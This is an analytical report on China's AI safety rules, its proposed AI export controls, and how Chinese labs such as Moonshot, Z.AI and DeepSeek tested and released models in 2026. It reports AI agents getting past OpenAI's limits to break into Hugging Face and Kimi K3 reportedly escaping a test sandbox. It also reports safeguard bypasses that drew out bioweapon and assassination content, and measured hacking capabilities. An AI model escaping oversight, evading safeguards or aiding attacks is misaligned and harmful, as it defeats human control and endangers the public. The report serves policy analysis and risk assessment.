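Regulators could still interpret the list to cover such dangers. The first group ends with "other content prohibited by laws", which could include instructions for making a bomb. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's incident guidelines of September 2025 include a model sharing hacking techniques as an example of harmful content. But a company that tests only for the risks named in the standard could pass without learning whether its model can plan an attack.

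The pass marks are also better suited to ordinary bad content than to rare disasters. A chatbot that answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse still passes. That may be tolerable for insults, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon can rephrase the question until the model answers. Refusals are an even weaker safeguard for open-weight models, because users can remove them with further training. A proper test of such a model measures what it can do with its refusals removed.

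### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework includes the dangers missing from the standard. TC260 first published it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. TC260 released the 2025 version with the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, under the guidance of the CAC. According to Sheehan and Singer, that version's acknowledgements name government-linked institutes, universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. It therefore gives a good idea of what experts close to the regulators were willing to endorse publicly.

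The first version divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. The second version added a class for wider effects on society and the economy, and a warning that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labour. It covers nearly 30 risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

The second version of the framework recommends leaving sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data, to keep terrorists from learning about them from a model. The standard, however, tells companies to filter their data for 29 of its 31 risks, none of which explicitly mentions weapons knowledge. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still train on the material that the framework recommends leaving out.

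The first two versions both describe the danger of AI that gathers resources and copies itself. To counter this, the second suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the second version's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to "AI breaking loose", as Reuters reported in The Standard. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology quoted by Sheehan and Singer, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the second version.

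An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time and the AI cannot bypass the switch. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot turn off their copies. The second version recognises that criminals could turn open models into "malicious models", but it proposes only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer find that answer unsatisfying, though they think it significant that an authoritative Chinese document acknowledged the danger at all.

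The framework is only guidance, so its recommendations can gain force only through standards or regulations. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards it would write to implement the first version. AI Safety in China reported in spring 2026 that TC260 had not yet updated this plan to match the second version.

### The 2026 policy on AI agents

The policy the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026 moves closer to binding rules, at least for agents. It divides an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say even over decisions the agent may make alone.

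"Operational loss of control" appears in a list of technical problems that also includes poisoned data, privacy leaks and software vulnerabilities. The policy does not define it, but in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists "behavioral loss-of-control" beside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, and traces all three to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. An agent that deletes a company's files without permission would fit this description, as would an AI that copies itself across the internet to escape its owners. The official's everyday examples of agents, such as phone assistants, suggest that the policy is mostly about cases like the first.

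The Reuters report in The Standard described China's policy on AI agents as requiring developers to get better at detecting and stopping misbehaviour. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reads more like a list of aims, which include to "develop" security tools, "study" testing methods and "explore" ways to trace an agent's actions. The policy is strictest in sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can impose filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, it relies mostly on companies' own checks.

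The policy is also meant to spread agents through the economy, and Geopolitechs summarises its approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The policy lists 19 uses for agents, Xinhua reported, and carries out a State Council plan for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to adopt agents and similar products by 2027.

Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts defend this approach by arguing that people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off. They are right that an agent needs resources to do damage. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past limits that OpenAI had set for them, so setting limits is not much reassurance.

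TC260's researchers have done some of the preparatory work for stricter rules. In a 90-page report, they identified 11 threats to the security of AI agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. AI Safety in China found that the report mainly addresses near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

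The mandatory standard now being drafted could make such advice binding. Its effect will depend most on whether it sets a measurable test for loss of control, such as whether an agent stops when told to, or only requires companies to have a procedure for handling it.

### What the rules leave out

The largest gap concerns unreleased models. Article 2 of the Chinese central government's 2023 measures exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without filing or testing it under those measures. Ordinary criminal and cybersecurity law would still apply, but mostly after something had gone wrong. Wang Lihong of the CAC has warned about models that broke into real systems during tests, so regulators know that models can cause harm before release.

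One regulation does apply to research before release. In spring 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Latham & Watkins describes these as projects that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, which doesn't clearly cover a model that is good at hacking. Developers also run their own committees or hire an outside centre, so the first review gives the state no direct check on a project. Still, officials could later add projects involving dangerous capabilities to the list that needs expert review.

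No binding rule described here requires a developer to test whether its model could evade human control, or help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The framework calls for a safety assessment system, and CAICT's voluntary tests cover some of these dangers.

The 2023 measures do not let regulators stop a training run either. For violations that other laws do not cover, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension stops the public from using a model, but it does not stop the company from training that model or a more powerful successor. Chinese officials could probably halt a project informally, given the party's power over companies, but there is no published rule for when they should do so.

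Chinese rules also largely exempt the publication of open-weight models, according to an article in *Science* by a group of Chinese experts, which AI Safety in China summarises. The experts think this exemption and the one for research help innovation, but they recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the risk of extreme misuse. Two of them, Zhang Linghan and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, also appear among the drafters of the 2025 standard, so at least some of the people who write China's rules see this gap. Companies' voluntary tests may cover part of the gap, and the proposed export limits could affect which models they publish abroad.

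Foreign laws go further on these dangers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and its code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report to the state on risks from their internal use of models. New York has passed a similar law, not yet in force, that will also require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

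### Enforcement

In the best-known case of Chinese regulators holding back AI products, the CAC delayed chatbot launches across the industry in 2023. The delay concerned the rules as a whole, not a dangerous ability in any one model.

Regulators have also acted against products already on the market, including the more than 3,500 that Brian Tse cited, but removing many small apps is different from confronting a leading developer. If the CAC refused a major model's filing and published its reasons, that would be better evidence of which dangers it takes seriously.

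The state has shown that it can overrule AI companies. In spring 2026, officials who review foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The officials were concerned about the company's ownership, not the safety of its agents.

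It is less certain how closely companies follow the detailed standards. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all of them. Outsiders also have trouble checking, because the authorities often publish the texts late. Officials finished two standards on training data and its annotation in April 2025, but as of that December CSET had found no public copy of either final text.

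### The general AI law

China could close several of these gaps with a general AI law, but the government is still researching one and has not committed to a timetable. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to PolicyCN. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo.

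Three groups of scholars have published proposals. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has outlined changes to its draft that would require developers to monitor and assess their models and take technical steps against catastrophes caused by loss of control. Another, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, wants safety standards for frontier models and clear accountability for extreme risks. The third, at Nanjing University, proposes a 13-page law of general principles that would leave the details to later rules. It would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and limit the state's use of AI.

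Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a general AI law. One argued that "conditions are not ripe", and AI Safety in China reports the worry that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Rigidity is a reasonable argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator inspect an unreleased model or suspend its training, since the regulator could update the thresholds as models improve. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend the most dangerous projects would create part of that power.

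## The proposed limits on exporting advanced AI models

On 16 October 2026, while a general AI law was still under study, China's commerce and science ministries proposed limits on exporting the country's most advanced AI. Their draft covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The bans and licence requirements are not yet in force, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies.

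Unlike China's chatbot rules, the proposed export limits would apply to models based partly on their size or capability, so they come closer to regulating frontier models specifically.

The ministries would add the 40 technologies to a catalogue of export bans and restrictions that dates from 2001. CSET explains that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a much longer list. The catalogue originally had little to do with security, but the ministries began adding security-related technologies in 2020, according to *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025), a note from CISTEC, a Japanese centre on trade controls. That year they also added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, which ChinaTalk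 (2026) describes as industries in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

### What the draft bans and what it licenses

Six of the 23 AI entries are bans and 17 are licences, by the count of the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N, 2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The main categories, as summarised by Colville and in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), are these:

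| Subject | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Systems that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, above set thresholds | Systems that help find flaws in software |
| Training data | Models trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely threaten the state, economy or society | Models trained on "important data", a lower category |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Other agents at the front of the industry |
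| Detecting fakes | Systems that check data crossing China's borders with at least 95 percent accuracy | Other detectors with at least 98 percent accuracy |
| Models and hardware | None | Core technology of leading models, designs for advanced chips, technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Colville adds that the ban on hacking systems also covers the ability to escape sandboxes and self-replicate. An AI would need both abilities to get out of human control and stay out, so this entry is the closest the draft comes to addressing the danger Xi mentioned in Shanghai.

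A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

Core technology includes a model's finished weights, source code, architecture designs, important checkpoints (versions saved during training) and methods that speed up training or use.

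No Chinese model has yet reached the computing threshold. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the most heavily trained Chinese models have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models do reach the size threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many build models that use only a small part of their parameters for any given task. Such models can be very large without much training computation, so a limit on computation alone would not cover them. But a developer could avoid the size limit by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

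The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because the draft does not specify whose ranking to use and existing rankings often differ. A model could need a licence because it came tenth in one narrow test, or because it was cheap and therefore popular.

### A model the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the draft would cover it on size alone. JT&N treats training on important data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, though a report in The Straits Times seems to suggest that a model must meet both conditions.

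Moonshot AI has already published K3's weights, which puts them outside the proposed controls. Its unpublished training code would still need a licence. Suppose, though, that Moonshot finishes a successor of the same size and has not yet released it. What it must do once the rule takes effect would depend on how foreigners get the model:

| How foreigners get the model | What Moonshot would need |
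|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) | No export licence |
| In a slimmed-down version that runs on their own devices | No export licence, though the ministry has not defined this category in detail |
| Through Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | An automatic licence |
| By downloading openly published weights | An automatic licence |
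| By receiving unpublished weights to run on their own servers | An ordinary licence, even if Moonshot keeps the intellectual property |
| By taking over Moonshot | An ordinary licence, on ChinaTalk's reading |

The differences follow from what the foreigner receives. Someone who sends questions to a website gets answers but cannot copy the model. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds the same distinction in the biomedical entries, which separate a reusable technology from the products and services built on it.

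Until the rule takes effect, Moonshot only has to register its exports and does not need permission for them. It must register before it sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and it must also register exports already under way. Moonshot would judge for itself whether its model matched an entry in the draft. If it did, Moonshot would report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the additions were still in draft, and thinks officials want the data to help them decide what to license.

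Under the final rule, officials could also stop a foreign takeover like that of Manus by refusing an export licence, instead of relying on their powers over foreign investment.

### More paperwork, or a limit on open release?

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, but a developer would still need a licence to publish a covered model for the first time. The effect on open-weight models therefore depends on how readily officials grant the "automatic licence".

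A commerce ministry spokesperson said companies would basically be able to export as soon as they reported, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take about ten working days, a delay that would matter little to a company that had spent months training a model. Colville expects open releases to continue and thinks officials mainly want to monitor them.

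But Colville also sees the licence as leverage, because officials could later use it to delay or block a release without changing the rule. In 2025 China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths largely by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run more efficiently. The draft controls methods of speeding up a leading model as well as the models themselves. DeepInfer supports what was then the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Colville thinks such a release would arguably need a licence, and that the draft's wording is broad enough to cover almost any advanced open-source AI.

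Early signs suggest that companies can keep publishing. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But a state outlet has an interest in showing that the system works, and registration is easier than obtaining a licence. The draft may even speed up publication for a time. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to release large models before the rule is final, since anything already public would be exempt.

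An automatic licence would do little for safety. If officials approve a release as soon as the company reports it, they have no time to find out whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

The ban on hacking systems could have a much larger effect, because a company cannot get a licence for a banned technology. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. JT&N suggests that this may depend partly on whether developers designed the system specifically or mainly for sensitive uses. On that reading, a future Kimi with dangerous hacking skills could still qualify for an automatic licence. If officials instead applied the ban to every model above the thresholds, they could stop a company from publishing its best model because it was too dangerous, a kind of restraint that defenders of China's record have struggled to find.

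### Preventing misuse or protecting an advantage

The official reason for the AI entries is safety. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the banned hacking technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the wrong hands, and that oversight would keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also mentioned the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, a phrase Xi used at the World AI Conference in July.

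The borrowed phrase is weak evidence that Xi's speech led to the draft, because officials had probably begun work before he spoke. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about such controls by 22 July, five days after the speech.

Another explanation, which state media have been fairly open about, is that China wants to keep valuable technology at home. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing the "outflow of core technologies", and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) said the draft showed China's resolve to protect them. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg, in the report The Straits Times carried,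 that AI, solar power and biotechnology are industries "where China holds a growing edge".

The hacking entries fit the official reason best, because criminals or foreign states could use such systems against China or anyone else. A government worried about misuse would restrict them first. The entries on core data and on agents in defence systems also concern security, though they protect the Chinese state's secrets more than the general public.

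The entries on chip design and computing clusters fit the commercial explanation better, as does the top-ten condition. A model is not more dangerous because it was cheap to train, and a high safety ranking would be an odd reason to restrict a model if the aim were safety. A model could also drop out of the top ten because others had improved, while remaining just as good at hacking.

The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated. That makes sense if the goal is to protect a commercial lead. It can also make sense for safety if foreigners can already get something equally dangerous elsewhere, but the ministry's stated test is whether the technology is still advanced.

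The thresholds for size and computation could serve either purpose, because larger models tend to be both more valuable and more dangerous. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's law on frontier models also use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold helps determine which developers must plan for catastrophes, while the Chinese draft's determines which ones need permission to export.

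Automatic licences for open-source releases fit neither explanation well, because publishing a model's weights gives the technology to everyone, including criminals. These licences make more sense as a way to keep Chinese models popular abroad. The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is using to court developing countries.

China's leaders may not see a conflict between the two main reasons. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The draft's mix of clauses suggests that officials had both reasons in mind. The draft is better evidence that they fear the misuse of powerful hacking tools than that they fear losing control of AI.

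### Why an export rule leaves danger inside China

The draft applies only when technology leaves China. A company could build a hacking system that the draft bans from export, use it, and sell it to Chinese customers without breaking the rule. The draft also would not close the gap in the 2023 measures for models that stay inside the company that made them.

This matters most for loss of control. Banning the export of an AI that can escape a sandbox and copy itself keeps foreigners from obtaining it, but the AI could still escape from the Chinese laboratory that holds it and spread to computers abroad.

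The draft could still help indirectly. A company would need to measure how well its system writes and conceals malicious code to decide whether the system crosses the hacking thresholds. If the ministries required proof of those measurements, China would have the beginnings of a test for dangerous capabilities, at least for exported models. So far, the registration duty has not required such proof. Companies classify their own technology and must report mainly details of the deal.

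### What happened after the comment period

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the additions as proposals and defended them against foreign criticism. On 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the scope of the registration duty were both unsettled.

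Earlier revisions took about six months to a year. The ministries published a draft covering battery technology on 2 January 2025 and the final version on 15 July. They published the previous draft in late 2022 and took about a year to finish it. At a similar pace, the AI entries would become final between spring and autumn 2027.

Companies may be able to change the proposed limits before then. The commerce ministry told reporters that it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, according to a reprint by IT之家. The law firm Han Kun (2024), in *因时而变*, found that the ministries narrowed or clarified some entries on frontier technologies in the 2023 revision after hearing from industry. AI companies have good reason to ask them to narrow or clarify the top-ten condition too, since a developer planning an overseas deal cannot know where its model will rank when the deal closes.

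## How Chinese companies test and release their models

Under current rules, Chinese companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model is too good at hacking to release. A company can publish a safety policy and then ignore it. A published test result is better evidence of care because outsiders can try to repeat the test, but the company may release the model whatever the result. A company that delays or weakens a model loses customers and prestige, so such cases are the best evidence. The two clearest are from August and October 2026.

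### What the companies promise

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments, which include testing models for safety and being more open about safety work. CAICT has a central role in such commitments, according to AI Safety in China.

The 2025 risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is more specific. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI that carries out AI research unsupervised, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each, a "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks an unacceptable level of danger. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and restrict how people use it. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models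 and found none past a red line. The framework is voluntary, but a company that adopted it would commit in advance to stopping at a stated point.

The big developers' own policies are vaguer, at least in Mint's summary, and an outsider can't tell from them how dangerous a model would have to be before the company withheld it. DeepSeek says it assesses safety and has testers attack its models throughout development, and that it adds safety examples to the training data. For agents, it recommends limiting their permissions, isolating complex tasks and having a human approve important actions. Alibaba lists reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight among its principles. Tencent has a framework covering data, algorithms and operations.

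AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, and Colville reported the same month that the company was expanding its safety testing. More staff and tests should help, but how much they help depends on whether the department can stop a launch.

### Two releases that companies changed for safety

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a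 working attack, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3 among the models Z.AI tested.

Z.AI had helped create this danger by training the model on hacking tasks. The company writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability still "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. A developer can therefore make a model much more dangerous without repeating the large initial training run that many proposed limits on AI would target.

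The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, in software that includes the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is little time to repair widely used software, and Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished its tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence. Z.AI did not publicly name any test result that would have led it to cancel the release.

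Moonshot went further in October by weakening the model itself. It removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept the model's general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

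If Moonshot's figures are right, the reduction was real but modest. K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, so people who download it get a more capable hacking tool than before. They could also train it further on the kind of data Moonshot removed.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit because the best American hacking models set that frontier, and their developers restrict access to them. Criminals who cannot use those models will turn to the best one they can download, so an open-weight model can make attacks easier while staying well below the frontier. The limit also rises whenever an American company trains a stronger model.

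Moonshot may also have been responding to a proposed export ban. It announced the change about a week after two ministries proposed banning the export of some AI hacking systems, and a model with weaker hacking abilities is less likely to fall under that ban.

### What American and British testers found

Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, has had the most detailed government testing of any recent Chinese release. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it between those dates and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

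On ExploitBench, K3 had to develop attacks from 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In the second test, The Last Ones, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave K3 initial access to the network and 10 attempts.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
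|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that gave the model full power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore far behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking in June. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the network attack and scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, against K3's 32 percent. K3's one complete attack suggests it could break into a small, badly defended company network if someone gave it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

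The finding about safeguards is better evidence of how careful Moonshot was. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or trying to break into the network. They tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so the test does not compare how often Chinese and American models refuse. But the public versions of the American models keep those safeguards on. Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

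Both testers work for governments that regard China as a rival, but they described their methods and published fairly reassuring results about K3's abilities, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. They called the results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

CAISI's interest is more obvious in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Security matters for judging responsibility, and the tests of hijacked agents that Remler cites come from CAISI. But costing more or having fewer users doesn't make a model less safe.

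CAISI's other reports on Chinese models have mostly measured ability. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at its launch, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Such a gap gives defenders time to prepare for the abilities of future open-weight models, but it does not show whether DeepSeek was careful.

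UK AISI has tested the Chinese models K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so Remler's complaint that the institute never mentioned Chinese models is out of date. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the open-weight models most likely to lead in hacking, and tested them with short tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks.

### What Chinese testers found

Chinese testers have also published unflattering results. According to ChinAI, in July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open-source models for writing code (nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek). It tested whether they produced faulty code and whether they would help with attacks. It rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk and three low-risk, and called the risk of the remaining one "controllable".

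People without expert skills got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, AI Safety in China reports, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose in only 53.7 percent of cases. These are poor results for models that anyone can download, and they are hard to dismiss as American propaganda because they come from a body under China's industry ministry.

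CAICT may well be too lenient with Chinese developers. Its ministry promotes the AI industry, and an industry alliance helps it recruit participants. CAICT also withholds most names. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200 percent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it, but customers choosing a model cannot use that warning because CAICT did not name the model.

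Concordia AI runs a broader comparison, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It rates the danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia launched the platform in 2025 because companies' reports on their own models followed no common standard and lacked independent checks, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In its first report, Concordia found that the risk had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas.

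In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia announced in August that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform also covers American developers, so the higher scores are evidence of growing danger across the industry rather than of Chinese carelessness in particular.

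Concordia has a stake in how people see Chinese AI safety. Its head, Brian Tse, argues publicly that China takes the subject seriously, and the group depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, one of which co-wrote its risk framework. Any bias it has is probably towards leniency, which makes its warnings more credible.

### Two problems with Kimi

The August 2026 report that Kimi K3 escaped from a UK AISI sandbox came from the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The firm may gain from publicity about such dangers. It blamed the escape on weak controls on the model, though an escape also depends on how well the testers built and configured the sandbox. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, The Standard reported.

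The following month, the British security company Mindgard said it had bypassed the safeguards of two Kimi models and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work in practice, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, which relayed a BBC report. Mindgard's business is testing AI systems, so it too has a commercial reason to publicise its findings. Even if the answers were useless, the safeguards should have kept the models from discussing either subject.

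Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside tests as "a key pillar for building better and safer AI" and was conducting an internal review (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). It said its models usually refused such requests in its own tests. According to the Israeli news site *Ynet*, Moonshot did not reject the findings but criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his company had warned Moonshot first and left out the main details of how it got past the safeguards.

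Moonshot was slow to follow up on the problem. Mindgard told the company about it on 27 July, sent more information about a week later, and published its report on 12 September. *24 Chasa* reports that Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC had contacted it for comment. Researchers find ways around the safeguards of most large models, so the delay is more unusual than the weakness. A company that took biological misuse seriously would want to know within days how the testers had got around its safeguards.

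### Why open weights change the problem

Mindgard gave its first warning on the day of Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights. An immediate fix would have protected people who used K3 through Moonshot's website, but it would not have changed copies on other people's computers.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and block them. Anthropic recently used this kind of oversight to disrupt attempts to misuse a model in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to Vallance. Users who download a model's weights avoid these controls and can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release, Axios reported.

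Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so an open-weight developer has to find any dangerous ability before release. It should therefore test for longer than a developer that can still withdraw its model.

The main reply is that defenders need strong models too. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 in July only after the safeguards on American frontier models had hindered their investigation. Investigators and attackers ask many of the same questions, and filters cannot always distinguish between them. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot also says that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems.

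This is a good argument for giving defenders powerful models, but a weaker one for giving them to everyone, because a developer can give vetted defenders access first, as Z.AI did for two weeks. However, a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may never get onto an American company's approved list, and in July the investigators were dealing with a break-in by one of those companies' own agents.

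Attackers have begun to use open models as well. In August researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. CAICT has warned that open-source communities make misuse easier, citing black-market hacking tools that anyone can install in minutes. But ChinAI points to an analysis that found these tools technically unimpressive. So far there is less evidence of harm from open-weight models than the warnings suggest, though most of it predates models as capable as GLM-5.3.

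Some experts favor a middle course between banning open-weight models and releasing them without restriction. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society. They estimate that the best open-weight models perform about 15 percent below closed ones, and the gap may keep shrinking. Preparation is the most dependable part of this plan because it does not depend on people leaving a downloaded model's safeguards in place.

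Chinese officials have so far allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from this that they did not consider the releases unacceptably dangerous. Officials may later introduce "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

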